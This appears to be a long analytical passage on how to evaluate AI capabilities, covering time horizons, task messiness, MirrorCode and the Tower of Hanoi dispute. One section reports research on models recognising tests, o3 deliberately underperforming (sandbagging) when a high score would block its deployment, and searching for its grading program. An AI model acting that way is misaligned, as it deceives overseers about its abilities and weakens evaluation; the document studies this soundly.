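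### When nobody knows the full list

Rein argues for tasks found in the wild because nobody fully understands why AI systems succeed or fail. This is a reply to the third premise, and it depends on random sampling, which includes every feature of the work, and every combination of features, at about the rate at which it occurs. In the worked example, an evaluator who drew real tasks at random would measure a success rate of about 37.5% without knowing about fuzziness or missing facts.

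This protection depends on how the tasks are sampled. If the evaluator excluded every task that required asking a colleague a question, perhaps because such tasks are hard to score automatically, the result would go back up to 50%. SWE-bench Verified uses screened issues, so it offers little protection against features that accompany unclear requests. A random sample also measures performance on only one body of work. A second company with mostly clear tasks would need its own sample, whereas an evaluator who knew which features drive performance could change their weights.

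Rein's experience suggests that a feature can be hard to measure even when someone has a good guess about what it is. He finds it intuitive that a task's difficulty depends on something like the number of actions it requires. METR has done some analysis of this, but he says good insights were hard to get. He has become more pessimistic about the idea, though he may try again.

Evaluators would also need a way to tell whether their list was complete. Filan suggests holding back 20% of the tasks and checking whether results on the rest predict results on those. Rein answers that the held-back tasks should differ systematically from the others, which METR had not tried, although its messiness analysis was a step in that direction. He is right, because in the worked example a random fifth of the suite would have the same 75% success rate as the rest, so the check would pass even though the success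 rate on real work was 37.5%.

In Rein's argument, realism is valuable because evaluators don't yet know which features drive performance. The argument supports using real tasks now, but it would weaken if evaluators found a short list of features that predicted success on new and different kinds of work.

### Models that recognise a test

Models that can detect when they are being tested challenge the second premise more directly. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, then a task's appearance is itself a feature that drives performance, and two tasks that differ only in appearance can give different results.

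*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine leading models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that study's results as an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acts with tools. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

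Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts, choosing the questions that worked best for each model. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. But some of the features models pick up on are unrelated to the task. In a separate experiment, six models judged transcripts of real use, each with replies written by one of the six. All six were more likely to classify a transcript as real use if a Claude model had written the replies. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like these transcripts seemed.

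They found that GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind tasks from SWE-bench and from GDPval, an OpenAI suite of economically valuable work. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it answered "test" about 90% of the time or more. The tasks had realistic origins and evidently a believable purpose, but the model still recognised them as benchmark material.

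Other researchers have examined models' internal activity instead of asking them questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity in six models could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) found that this separation improves with model size, following a power law.

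A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound, and they also have to assume that the models answer honestly. Evidence about unprompted recognition comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study with OpenAI that used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% for a version from early in its capability training to 20.6% for a later one. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn points out that the model may also have recognised the test in some of the other 80% without writing so.

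The rate does not always rise from one model to the next. Forkast, a trade news outlet, reported in 2026 that Apollo found written recognition of testing in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests or just mention them less often.

### Behaviour and capability

All these percentages come from tests of behaviour, as does most of the evidence that recognition changes results. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed its written reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to know what a model tends to do, but they don't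 show that its score on a coding test is wrong.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) also examined o3's reasoning on OpenAI's internal tests of hard engineering over the same stretch of training. Written recognition of an alignment test stayed at zero throughout, which offers limited reassurance because a model has little reason to describe an engineering problem as a test of its alignment. Reasoning of any kind about how someone might grade or monitor the work, a broader category, increased on both the engineering and the alignment tests.

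A capability score would be too low if a model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) warns that rules based on evaluations could then systematically underestimate what models can do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3 sometimes sandbagged on a set of questions where it learned that a high score would lead its developers to remove the ability and not deploy the model. The rate was 1.7% of samples late in capability training and 10.8% in the released model.

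The evaluators had told o3 that it was in an evaluation, so the realism of the test was not at issue. The stated consequence of its score seems to have mattered more. During capability training, o3's reasoning about the evaluation increased when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would. Few coding benchmarks attach a penalty to a high score. Tests of dangerous capabilities are more prone to this problem, because a high score on them can actually lead to restrictions.

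The size of the effect also matters. If a model that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time failed on purpose in 10.8% of its attempts, its score would fall to about 71%. That error is smaller than the ones in the worked example, and repeated attempts would reveal much of the missing ability. A model that held back every time would be a far worse problem, and detection methods are still underdeveloped. Neuropsychologists use forced-choice questions to check whether patients may be feigning a disability. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score at chance, so a score well below chance reveals knowledge. *Below-Chance Blindness* reports that small models instructed to underperform did not show this pattern.

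Recognizing a test can also raise a model's capability score, if the model uses that knowledge to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. Hobbhahn says the late version of o3 regularly looked for the program that would grade it. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the observed rate of successful cheating in the training environments remained very low over this period.

Someone who accepts the original argument can respond by adding to F whether the system believes the task is a test. The second premise then survives, but the fourth becomes more demanding. A model at work is usually not being tested, so the suite needs tasks that the model believes are real work. If a model's effort depends on that belief, evaluators have to care about how realistic the tasks look.

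Evaluators still have to care about how the task appears to the model, and an accurate task won't necessarily be convincing. Apollo once built a test in which a model from OpenAI's o4-mini series was supposed to learn something about its successor. The model would not accept that o4 or o5 existed and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5. Apollo had to change the whole scenario to fit the model's mistaken beliefs before the model found it plausible.

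## Which features are known to drive performance

The argument for artificial tasks depends on finding a list of features that is short enough to measure but includes everything about a task that helps predict success. Of the candidate features, evaluators have the most data on how long a task takes a skilled person, which METR uses to calculate time horizons.

### Human completion time

METR's model, with the logistic function written out, is

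$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *t* is the human time, *h* the time horizon and β the steepness of the curve. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of about 0.6 for METR's own suite. That value fits logarithms to base 2, so the bracket counts doublings. For o3, whose horizon was 110 minutes, a task of 220 minutes is one doubling too long. The bracket is −1, and the predicted chance of success is σ(−0.6), or 35%. It is 23% for a task of 440 minutes and 65% for one of 55 minutes. For an 80% chance, the task would have to take people only about 22 minutes.

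Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in models' average success rate. But their tasks run from one second to many hours, and we would expect models to find the one-second tasks easier. Among tasks of similar length, human time predicts success much less well, and Kwa and colleagues say that tasks with the same time rating vary widely in difficulty for models. Two of the hardest tasks for their length require the model to guess a hidden function when each probe of the function counts against it.

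Kwa and colleagues also calculated the difference between each model's actual success on each task and the success the formula predicted. These differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of models, so models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues take this as a sign that other features matter, but errors in the human times would produce the same pattern. For example, if METR rated a 20-minute task at an hour, every model would seem to do unexpectedly well on it.

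Such errors are probably common. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. With β at 0.6, a threefold error changes a predicted 50% chance of success to 28% or 72%. So some of the variation that human time leaves unexplained is noise, which adding more features is unlikely to remove.

The prediction also depends on whose time the evaluator uses. One of METR's own software issues required simple comments in ten Python files. Maintainers needed less than five minutes, while an outside contractor needed 93. For a model with o1's horizon of 39 minutes, the formula gives an 86% chance of success based on the maintainers' time and 32% based on the contractor's. Models failed in all 30 attempts, so the contractor's time gives the better prediction here, but even 32% is too high.

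### Computer use, video and freelance jobs

The time a task takes humans predicts model success much less well across different kinds of work than within one. METR applied the formula to existing benchmarks and found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, competition mathematics and science questions. Horizons for visual computer use (operating websites and desktop programs) were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes for software and two minutes for computer use would complete 97% of two-minute software tasks, but only half of the two-minute tasks in a browser or spreadsheet.

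These estimates are rough because many benchmarks publish only an overall score, and for those METR had to assume that β was 0.6 and work backwards to the horizon. But the gap also appears in the raw scores. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, people took a median of about 112 seconds on OSWorld's computer tasks and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%.

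Models have become much better at computer use since then, but their horizons for software have grown too. Claude Fable 5's 86% on OSWorld-Verified would correspond to a horizon of about 15 minutes, if the benchmark's tasks took people about as long as OSWorld's and β was still 0.6. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on software was about 12 hours, nearly 50 times as long. The real gap may be smaller, since a few faulty tasks can hold down a score already close to the maximum. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

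Poor mouse control could explain part of the original gap. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. But models also had short horizons on WebArena, a set of website tasks where they could read the page's structure as text. METR doesn't claim to fully explain the gap.

Length sometimes has little effect on performance. On Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on those lasting 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspected that long videos might just contain more irrelevant material, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a second benchmark that records how much of each video is needed for the answer. The length of the relevant material also made little or no difference. METR's best guess is that a question about a long video doesn't require many more steps than a question about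 a short one. Video length is an imperfect measure of human time, because a person who can skip through a long video may answer a question about it quickly.

SWE-Lancer consists of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork, with payments of over $1 million in total. o1's success rate did not vary significantly with price, which is a plausible substitute for human time because one would expect expensive jobs to take longer and be harder. METR was surprised by this result, because the jobs seem to require much the same skills as its own tasks. A price may also reflect the client's budget or a tight deadline, and nobody timed people on the jobs, so the result doesn't show that human time would also have failed to predict success. It does show that the price of a real job can be nearly useless for predicting whether a model can do it.

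A feature can also stop predicting success as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, how long humans take on a question seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's results fairly well, but not those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The data are noisy, but this fits the definition of a performance-driving feature, which is relative to a particular system. A list of such features established for one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for later ones.

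### Messiness

Kwa and colleagues looked for features that make real work harder than benchmark tasks of the same length. They chose 16 that they expected to affect AI systems. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent in the HCAST tasks and in RE-Bench, a small set of eight-hour machine-learning tasks. The number present is the task's messiness score. Here are six of the features:

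- Irreversible mistakes: someone with weak skills for the field would have more than a 20% chance of doing permanent damage to their score in the first half of the work.
- Difficult counterfactuals: the worker can't easily tell which effects are due to their own actions. An engineer might be speeding up a computer network that sometimes slows down for unrelated reasons.
- Implicit requirements: a solution could meet every stated condition and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this. A small language model might be accurate enough but take a minute to produce each word fragment.
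- No provided verification: the worker has no ready-made way to check an answer, and checking it takes real effort.
- Novel situation: an unusual constraint is a major source of the difficulty.
- Real-life source: the task comes from a real problem, or represents a complete piece of real work, and nobody has simplified it.

The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Among tasks that take humans equally long, each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success rate that human completion time did not (R² = 0.251), which is a lot for such a crude count.

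Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and Kwa and colleagues adjusted for length first. Any difficulty shared by length and messiness therefore counts towards length, which could make the effect of messiness look too small. But they also warn of a bias in the other direction, because they picked features that seemed to trouble current models and included only those they expected to make tasks harder. They therefore expect adjustments for messiness to work less well for much older or newer models.

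Performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. Among tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This is some evidence that the models were not just getting better at tidy benchmark problems. But the average messiness score across the suite was only 3.2, so the messier group was messy only relative to the other tasks in the suite.

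Much real work is messier than any task in the data. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15 for messiness. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at tasks of a certain length and average messiness. If each further point lowers its success rate by 8.1 percentage points, the rate is 3% at a score of 9 and an impossible −46% at a score of 15. Kwa and colleagues offer this straight line only as a rough summary of their data. A curve that has the same slope at 50% but can't go below zero gives 13% and 2%. The choice between the line and the curve changes the forecast at a score of 9 about fourfold, and there are no results at that level to show which is better.

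The count also doesn't show whether a task's origin matters once the other features are known. Real-life source is one of the 16 features and adds one point, the same as an irreversible mistake. Testing the argument's second premise would require estimating the effect of real-life source with the other 15 features held fixed.

Kwa and colleagues made one task messier on purpose. In the original, the model searches through folders of papers to answer a question about "the AR report". In the altered version, the folders have random numbers for names, the files are called things like "final", and the question no longer mentions the report. The typical time humans took rose from 24 to 53 minutes. By the formula, o1's success rate should have fallen from 34% to about 21%, but it rose to 50%. There were only about a hundred runs in all, so the rise could be due to chance, but a true fall as large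 as the predicted one is unlikely.

The altered task slowed people down but helped o1, apparently because the report was actually called "ARA". Given the name "AR report", o1 often searched for exactly that phrase, found nothing and guessed. It searched more broadly when the task didn't give the name. The altered task has different file names and a different question, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. The reason for this difference between people and the model would be hard to anticipate from any general list of features.

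### A search that found little

In 2026, a researcher with access to METR's data tried to find out which features make some tasks unexpectedly easy for newer models. GPT-5.4 graded METR's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on about 25 features, most of them marked as present or absent. It worked inside each task's environment, with the same tools as a model attempting the task.

Several features concerned checking, such as whether the worker can easily find out its exact score or a good approximation. Others concerned the structure of the work, such as whether a team could divide it up and whether the worker might have to abandon a half-finished solution. The list also included similarity to tasks that AI developers probably use in training, and whether known methods are enough.

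The researcher then took each model's success rate on a task and subtracted the rate predicted by that model's time-horizon curve to get a residual. To get one number per task, the researcher averaged the residuals of two OpenAI models (GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2) and two Anthropic models (versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Claude Opus). A positive number meant the models did better than the task's length would suggest.

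Almost none of the features predicted the residuals. Before running the full analysis, the researcher had named three as the most promising. Their effects were small, with wide margins of error, and one went in the wrong direction. Of the wider set, only one feature reached statistical significance in the expected direction: whether a model could solve the task entirely by combining methods it had already learned. It did so narrowly, and on only one of three measures.

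This is compatible with the messiness result, because the search could easily have missed 16 weak effects that together matter a good deal. The messiness score totals 16 features, and its R² of 0.251 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.5. If the features were independent and contributed equally, each would have a correlation of only about −0.125. METR's suite now has about 160 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. With that many tasks and 25 features to test, a correlation would have to be roughly 0.24 to stand out from chance, or higher because many of the tasks are similar.

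The researcher still believes that models are much stronger on some kinds of task than others, and suspects that problems with the analysis or the data hid the difference. Some features had vague definitions, and spot checks of GPT-5.4's grades were limited. Reducing a feature such as "needs new ideas" to yes or no also loses information. The residuals are noisy, partly because of errors in the human times. Models that cheat get a score of zero, even on tasks they might have solved honestly. Several features may also matter at once and depend on each other in complicated ways.

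The most convincing explanation is that METR's suite is too narrow. All its tasks involve software and can be scored by a program, and most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Even if models do far better on tasks that are easy to check, a comparison can show this only if it also includes tasks that are very hard to check, and the suite has few or none. A study of whether height helps in basketball would have the same problem if it included only professional players.

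### Work that is cheap to check

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that models perform better on tasks that are easy and take few resources to check. He estimates that on software engineering (SWE) tasks of this kind that also need few new ideas, models had a time horizon about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of about four, and thinks that well over 100 is plausible.

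Greenblatt thinks AI models perform better on tasks where work is easy to check, for two reasons. AI companies can more easily train models on such tasks, because a program can reward correct answers. When the model later works on a similar task, it can also write tests, run them and repair whatever fails, so a mistake that would otherwise ruin the project takes only some extra computation to correct. Easy checking should help less where progress depends on a clever idea or on getting the overall design right before starting.

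His estimate of the factor rests largely on demonstrations and his own experience. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, offers more systematic evidence. Models have to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. Epoch AI gives the model documentation, examples and a working copy of each program, so it can try any input and see the correct output. The model can run its own version against a set of visible tests as often as it likes. On average 34% of the tests are hidden, which prevents a model from passing by memorizing the visible answers. A rebuilt program counts as a full solution only if its output is exactly right on every test.

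One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. They failed under the strict rule, which requires passing every test, but the one error involved an obscure command for editing dates.

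Epoch AI's estimate for gotree is equivalent to 80 to 680 hours of work, at 40 hours a week. For a model with Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon on METR's suite, the formula gives a 3% to 16% chance of success. Claude Opus 4.7 is a later model and probably has a longer horizon, and one impressive example doesn't establish a success rate. But The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the whole benchmark. Every model still failed on the most complex programs.

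*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented its first results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The word "some" matters because two tasks that would each take an engineer a month can differ enormously in difficulty for a model. Human time alone is therefore not enough to predict performance, even within software.

It is much less clear that easy checking explains the models' performance, because MirrorCode's tasks also come with an exact specification, require no contact with other people and resemble work that developers may already use for training. The budgets are also generous, with one run lasting 19 days and costing $2,600. The original programs are public, so models may have seen their code. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some they seemed to remember. It concludes that memorization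 did not dominate the results, but can't rule out that it helped.

A comment on Greenblatt's post suggests another explanation, that these projects are easy to divide. An engineer who knew little about the whole program could pick one failing test, see what the original does, make the test pass and hand over to the next person. A huge team of such engineers might finish the job even if each worked for only a few days. The relevant task length would then be a few days, and the model's apparent horizon of months would mostly reflect how easily the work divides. Greenblatt broadly agrees but adds that models may become especially good at working this way.

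To separate these explanations, evaluators could give a model the same program to rebuild with and without the tool that runs the visible tests, and with and without the working copy. If performance fell sharply without them, checking would be the likely cause. They could also compare programs made of many independent commands with equally long programs whose parts all depend on each other. These comparisons would require artificial variants of a realistic task, since no employer would withhold useful tests from an engineer.

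### Eighteen demand scales

Human time and messiness describe a task with only one or two numbers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) uses 18 scales, each measuring how much of one thing a task demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is (atypicality) and how much work it involves (volume).

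Volume is on the list because a task can be hard without requiring much skill. If a model gets each of ten simple additions right 90% of the time, and a test requires all ten to be correct, the model will pass about 35% of the time. A test designer who overlooked the effect of volume would underestimate the model's arithmetic.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above", with a written description and three example questions for each level. A well-known psychology puzzle asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moved it while Sally was away. The puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model uses the descriptions to assign levels, and Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against human ones. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings in all.

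To describe an AI system, Zhou and colleagues run it on these questions and plot how its success falls as the demand on each scale rises. The 18 curves give 18 ability levels, on the same scales as the demands. In their four-scale example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds the second ability. Its extra ability on the third scale doesn't help. The messiness score instead adds up the features and treats them as equally important.

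To predict performance, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a separate statistical model, which they call an assessor, for each AI system. The assessor uses a question's demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess to estimate the chance that the system will answer correctly. The guessing measure is needed because random guessing among four multiple-choice options is right 25% of the time.

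They tested such assessors on 15 language models. The assessors predicted success on individual questions better than methods that use the question's text without identifying its demands. Their advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks not used in training. Testing on new tasks and benchmarks is a far better check than holding back a random share of the same suite, and the result is encouraging for predicting performance from a list of features. But an assessor can outperform other methods and still make many wrong predictions, so the advantage doesn't show that the 18 scales are sufficient.

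The questions also differ from a week of software engineering. They come from common language-model benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues leave interactive and adaptive tests for later work. A scale for logical reasoning can't measure what a model does when a colleague gives conflicting instructions or a wrong command deletes the data.

Eighteen scales with six levels each also allow about 100 trillion combinations, far more than the 16 messiness features, so an assessor has to estimate performance on nearly all of them from combinations that look similar.

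### Four criteria for a useful feature

One proposal for forecasters is to record several attributes of every task and see which of them predict success. It sets four criteria for a useful attribute:

1. Measurable: evaluators can find its value before any AI system can do the task.
2. Interpretable: people have some sense of what the value means for real work.
3. Stable: the level that AI systems can handle changes over time in a regular way.
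4. Sufficient: it accounts for most of what makes a task hard.

Human time does well on the second and third criteria. People know roughly what a day's work is, and the time horizon has grown fairly regularly. Human time fails the fourth criterion, as the comparison with computer use showed most clearly. It is also becoming difficult to measure, because few engineers will spend weeks on a task without using AI. Epoch AI had to estimate the human time for gotree. The price of a freelance job is easy to record and understand, but SWE-Lancer suggests that it is only weakly related to difficulty. The 18 demand scales may come closer to sufficiency, but few employers could describe their work as a list of 18 levels.

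The proposal's preferred replacement for human time is the combined cost of the human and AI labour needed to finish a task. People could then use AI as they normally would while evaluators measured how hard the task was, and an expert's hour would count for more than a beginner's. Several people could also work on the same task. However, this measure would be unstable because AI labour gets cheaper and people change how they use it. The same task might cost $5,000 in early 2026 and $500 a year later. The suggested remedy is to keep separately dated sets of tasks, each with the costs of its own period.

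Recording several attributes could bring evaluators closer to sufficiency, but would make the task descriptions harder to interpret. Most people can guess how much of their job consists of two-hour tasks, but hardly anyone could say how much consists of two-hour tasks that cost $300, are worth $1,000 to the client and require one fact from a colleague. Without knowing this, an evaluator can't tell whether a suite has the right mix of tasks, however well the attributes predict success within it.

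## Tasks built to isolate one ability

The features that drive performance tend to occur together in existing tasks, as length and messiness do in METR's suite. An evaluator who builds the tasks can change one feature and hold the rest fixed, so a drop in the success rate should have only one cause. A program can generate new tasks at any time, which rules out memorized answers. The evaluator also knows the correct result of every step, so they can easily find where a failed attempt first went wrong.

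### Carrying out a given plan

A language model that fails at a long task may lack a fact, plan badly, or make mistakes carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a test in which only the last of these can cause failure.

The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it also receives one or more of these words, and it has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, a model that receives "apple" in the first turn and "chair" in the second should answer 12 and then −18. The model needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary, and it doesn't have to plan because the words it receives determine which numbers to add. The experimenters can change the number of turns, or the number of words per turn, without changing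 anything else.

In the first experiment, seven open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and were told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Some simple arithmetic explains how a model can be nearly perfect at one step and poor at 15. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing *t* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *t* times. The length at which it succeeds with probability *s* is

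$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a benchmark of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use this to reconcile small gains on short benchmarks with METR's exponential trend in task length. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete, so that length can keep doubling while accuracy per step goes from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%.

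In practice *p*, the accuracy per turn, did not stay constant but fell as the task went on. This could have been because the text was getting longer or because the model's own earlier mistakes were causing new ones. The two are hard to separate in an ordinary conversation, because a longer conversation usually contains more mistakes, so Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history. When they made all the previous answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length explained part of the drop. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as they inserted more. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history but still got worse when the history contained errors, while versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not get worse.

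They also measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could add at most six. Among models that reason first, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini one in 540. These error rates are rough, since a model can add numbers in any order and may catch some of its mistakes.

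Sinha and colleagues say that progress on their test is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Real work offers many possible actions and often several good plans, and a worker can undo some mistakes. But they also found self-conditioning in three benchmarks that are more realistic, including one about online shopping.

The arithmetic is also roughly right for METR's suite. On AXRP, Rein mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord fitted METR's results by assuming a constant chance of a fatal error for each minute a human would need for the task. On that assumption, the 80% horizon should be about three times shorter than the 50% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 3.1). Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. Rein says METR's logistic curve fits better, and suspects this is because the suite combines different kinds of tasks. If some kinds have a much higher error rate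 than others, success across the suite will fall more gradually with task length than it would for any one kind.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The execution study was partly a reply to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple drew a more pessimistic conclusion from models' failures at long, simple tasks. They gave models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could control. In one of these, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The model writes out its moves and a simulator checks each one.

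Models trained to reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did better than their ordinary counterparts on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds fell to near-zero accuracy on larger ones. As puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also started to write less reasoning, although they were allowed to write much more. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and might face fundamental barriers.

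*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the test. The models could output at most 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, so even a perfect player would fail at 13. Some models stopped early and wrote that they wanted to avoid a very long answer. River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, had a worse problem. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, but Apple had counted these cases as failures.

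Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. But Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times.

Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version, which dropped the impossible River Crossing cases and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They noted that the collapse began at seven or eight disks, far below the output limit, and that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They compared Lawsen's test, which let models write a program, to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand, when the teacher already has the answers and wants to know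 what the student understands.

Lawsen had conceded that the collapse came before the limit, so output length can't be the whole explanation. But Apple's own figures suggest a less dramatic explanation than a failure of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of at most 25 attempts, which is consistent with a constant error rate of about 0.7% per move. The same error rate would give a success rate of about 3% with nine disks and 0.1% with ten. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that gets each move right 99.3% of the time will seem to collapse within a disk or two. A constant error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

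Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed a more careful version of the same idea. They suppose that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. The errors are correlated, so a constant error rate fits badly. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and a number *q* of plausible ways to go wrong. When *q* is 2, it reduces to

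$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where *a* is accuracy and *c* is the length of the task. A model that succeeds half the time at length 100 would then succeed 94% of the time at length 50 and 16% at length 200. With a constant error rate it would be 71% and 25%. So accuracy stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, which looks even more like a collapse. They tested the formula on eight tasks, including Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, though it failed completely in one.

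*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. The model still struggled at around eight disks, but it solved solvable River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. Those large puzzles have a simple solution when the boat holds four people, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is over. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs, which Apple had used to control difficulty, is a poor measure of it.

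The collapse disappears when the model is run differently. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits Tower of Hanoi into single moves and chooses each move by voting among the model's answers. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The model could evidently do each step, but the designers had divided the work for it.

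Access to code can have a similar effect. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a puzzle around a hidden logical formula with many terms. The model receives the terms found so far and some new data, and has to work out the next term. This is enough information to solve the puzzle, and an efficient method exists. Without tools, both small and frontier models became much less likely to find the next term as the list grew. This drop did not occur when they could write and run code.

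It was reasonable for Apple to test reasoning without tools, and its scores are some evidence of how long early-2025 models could keep going unaided. But they greatly understate what the same models could do for an employer, who would have no reason to forbid them from using a program for a job that needs 32,767 moves.

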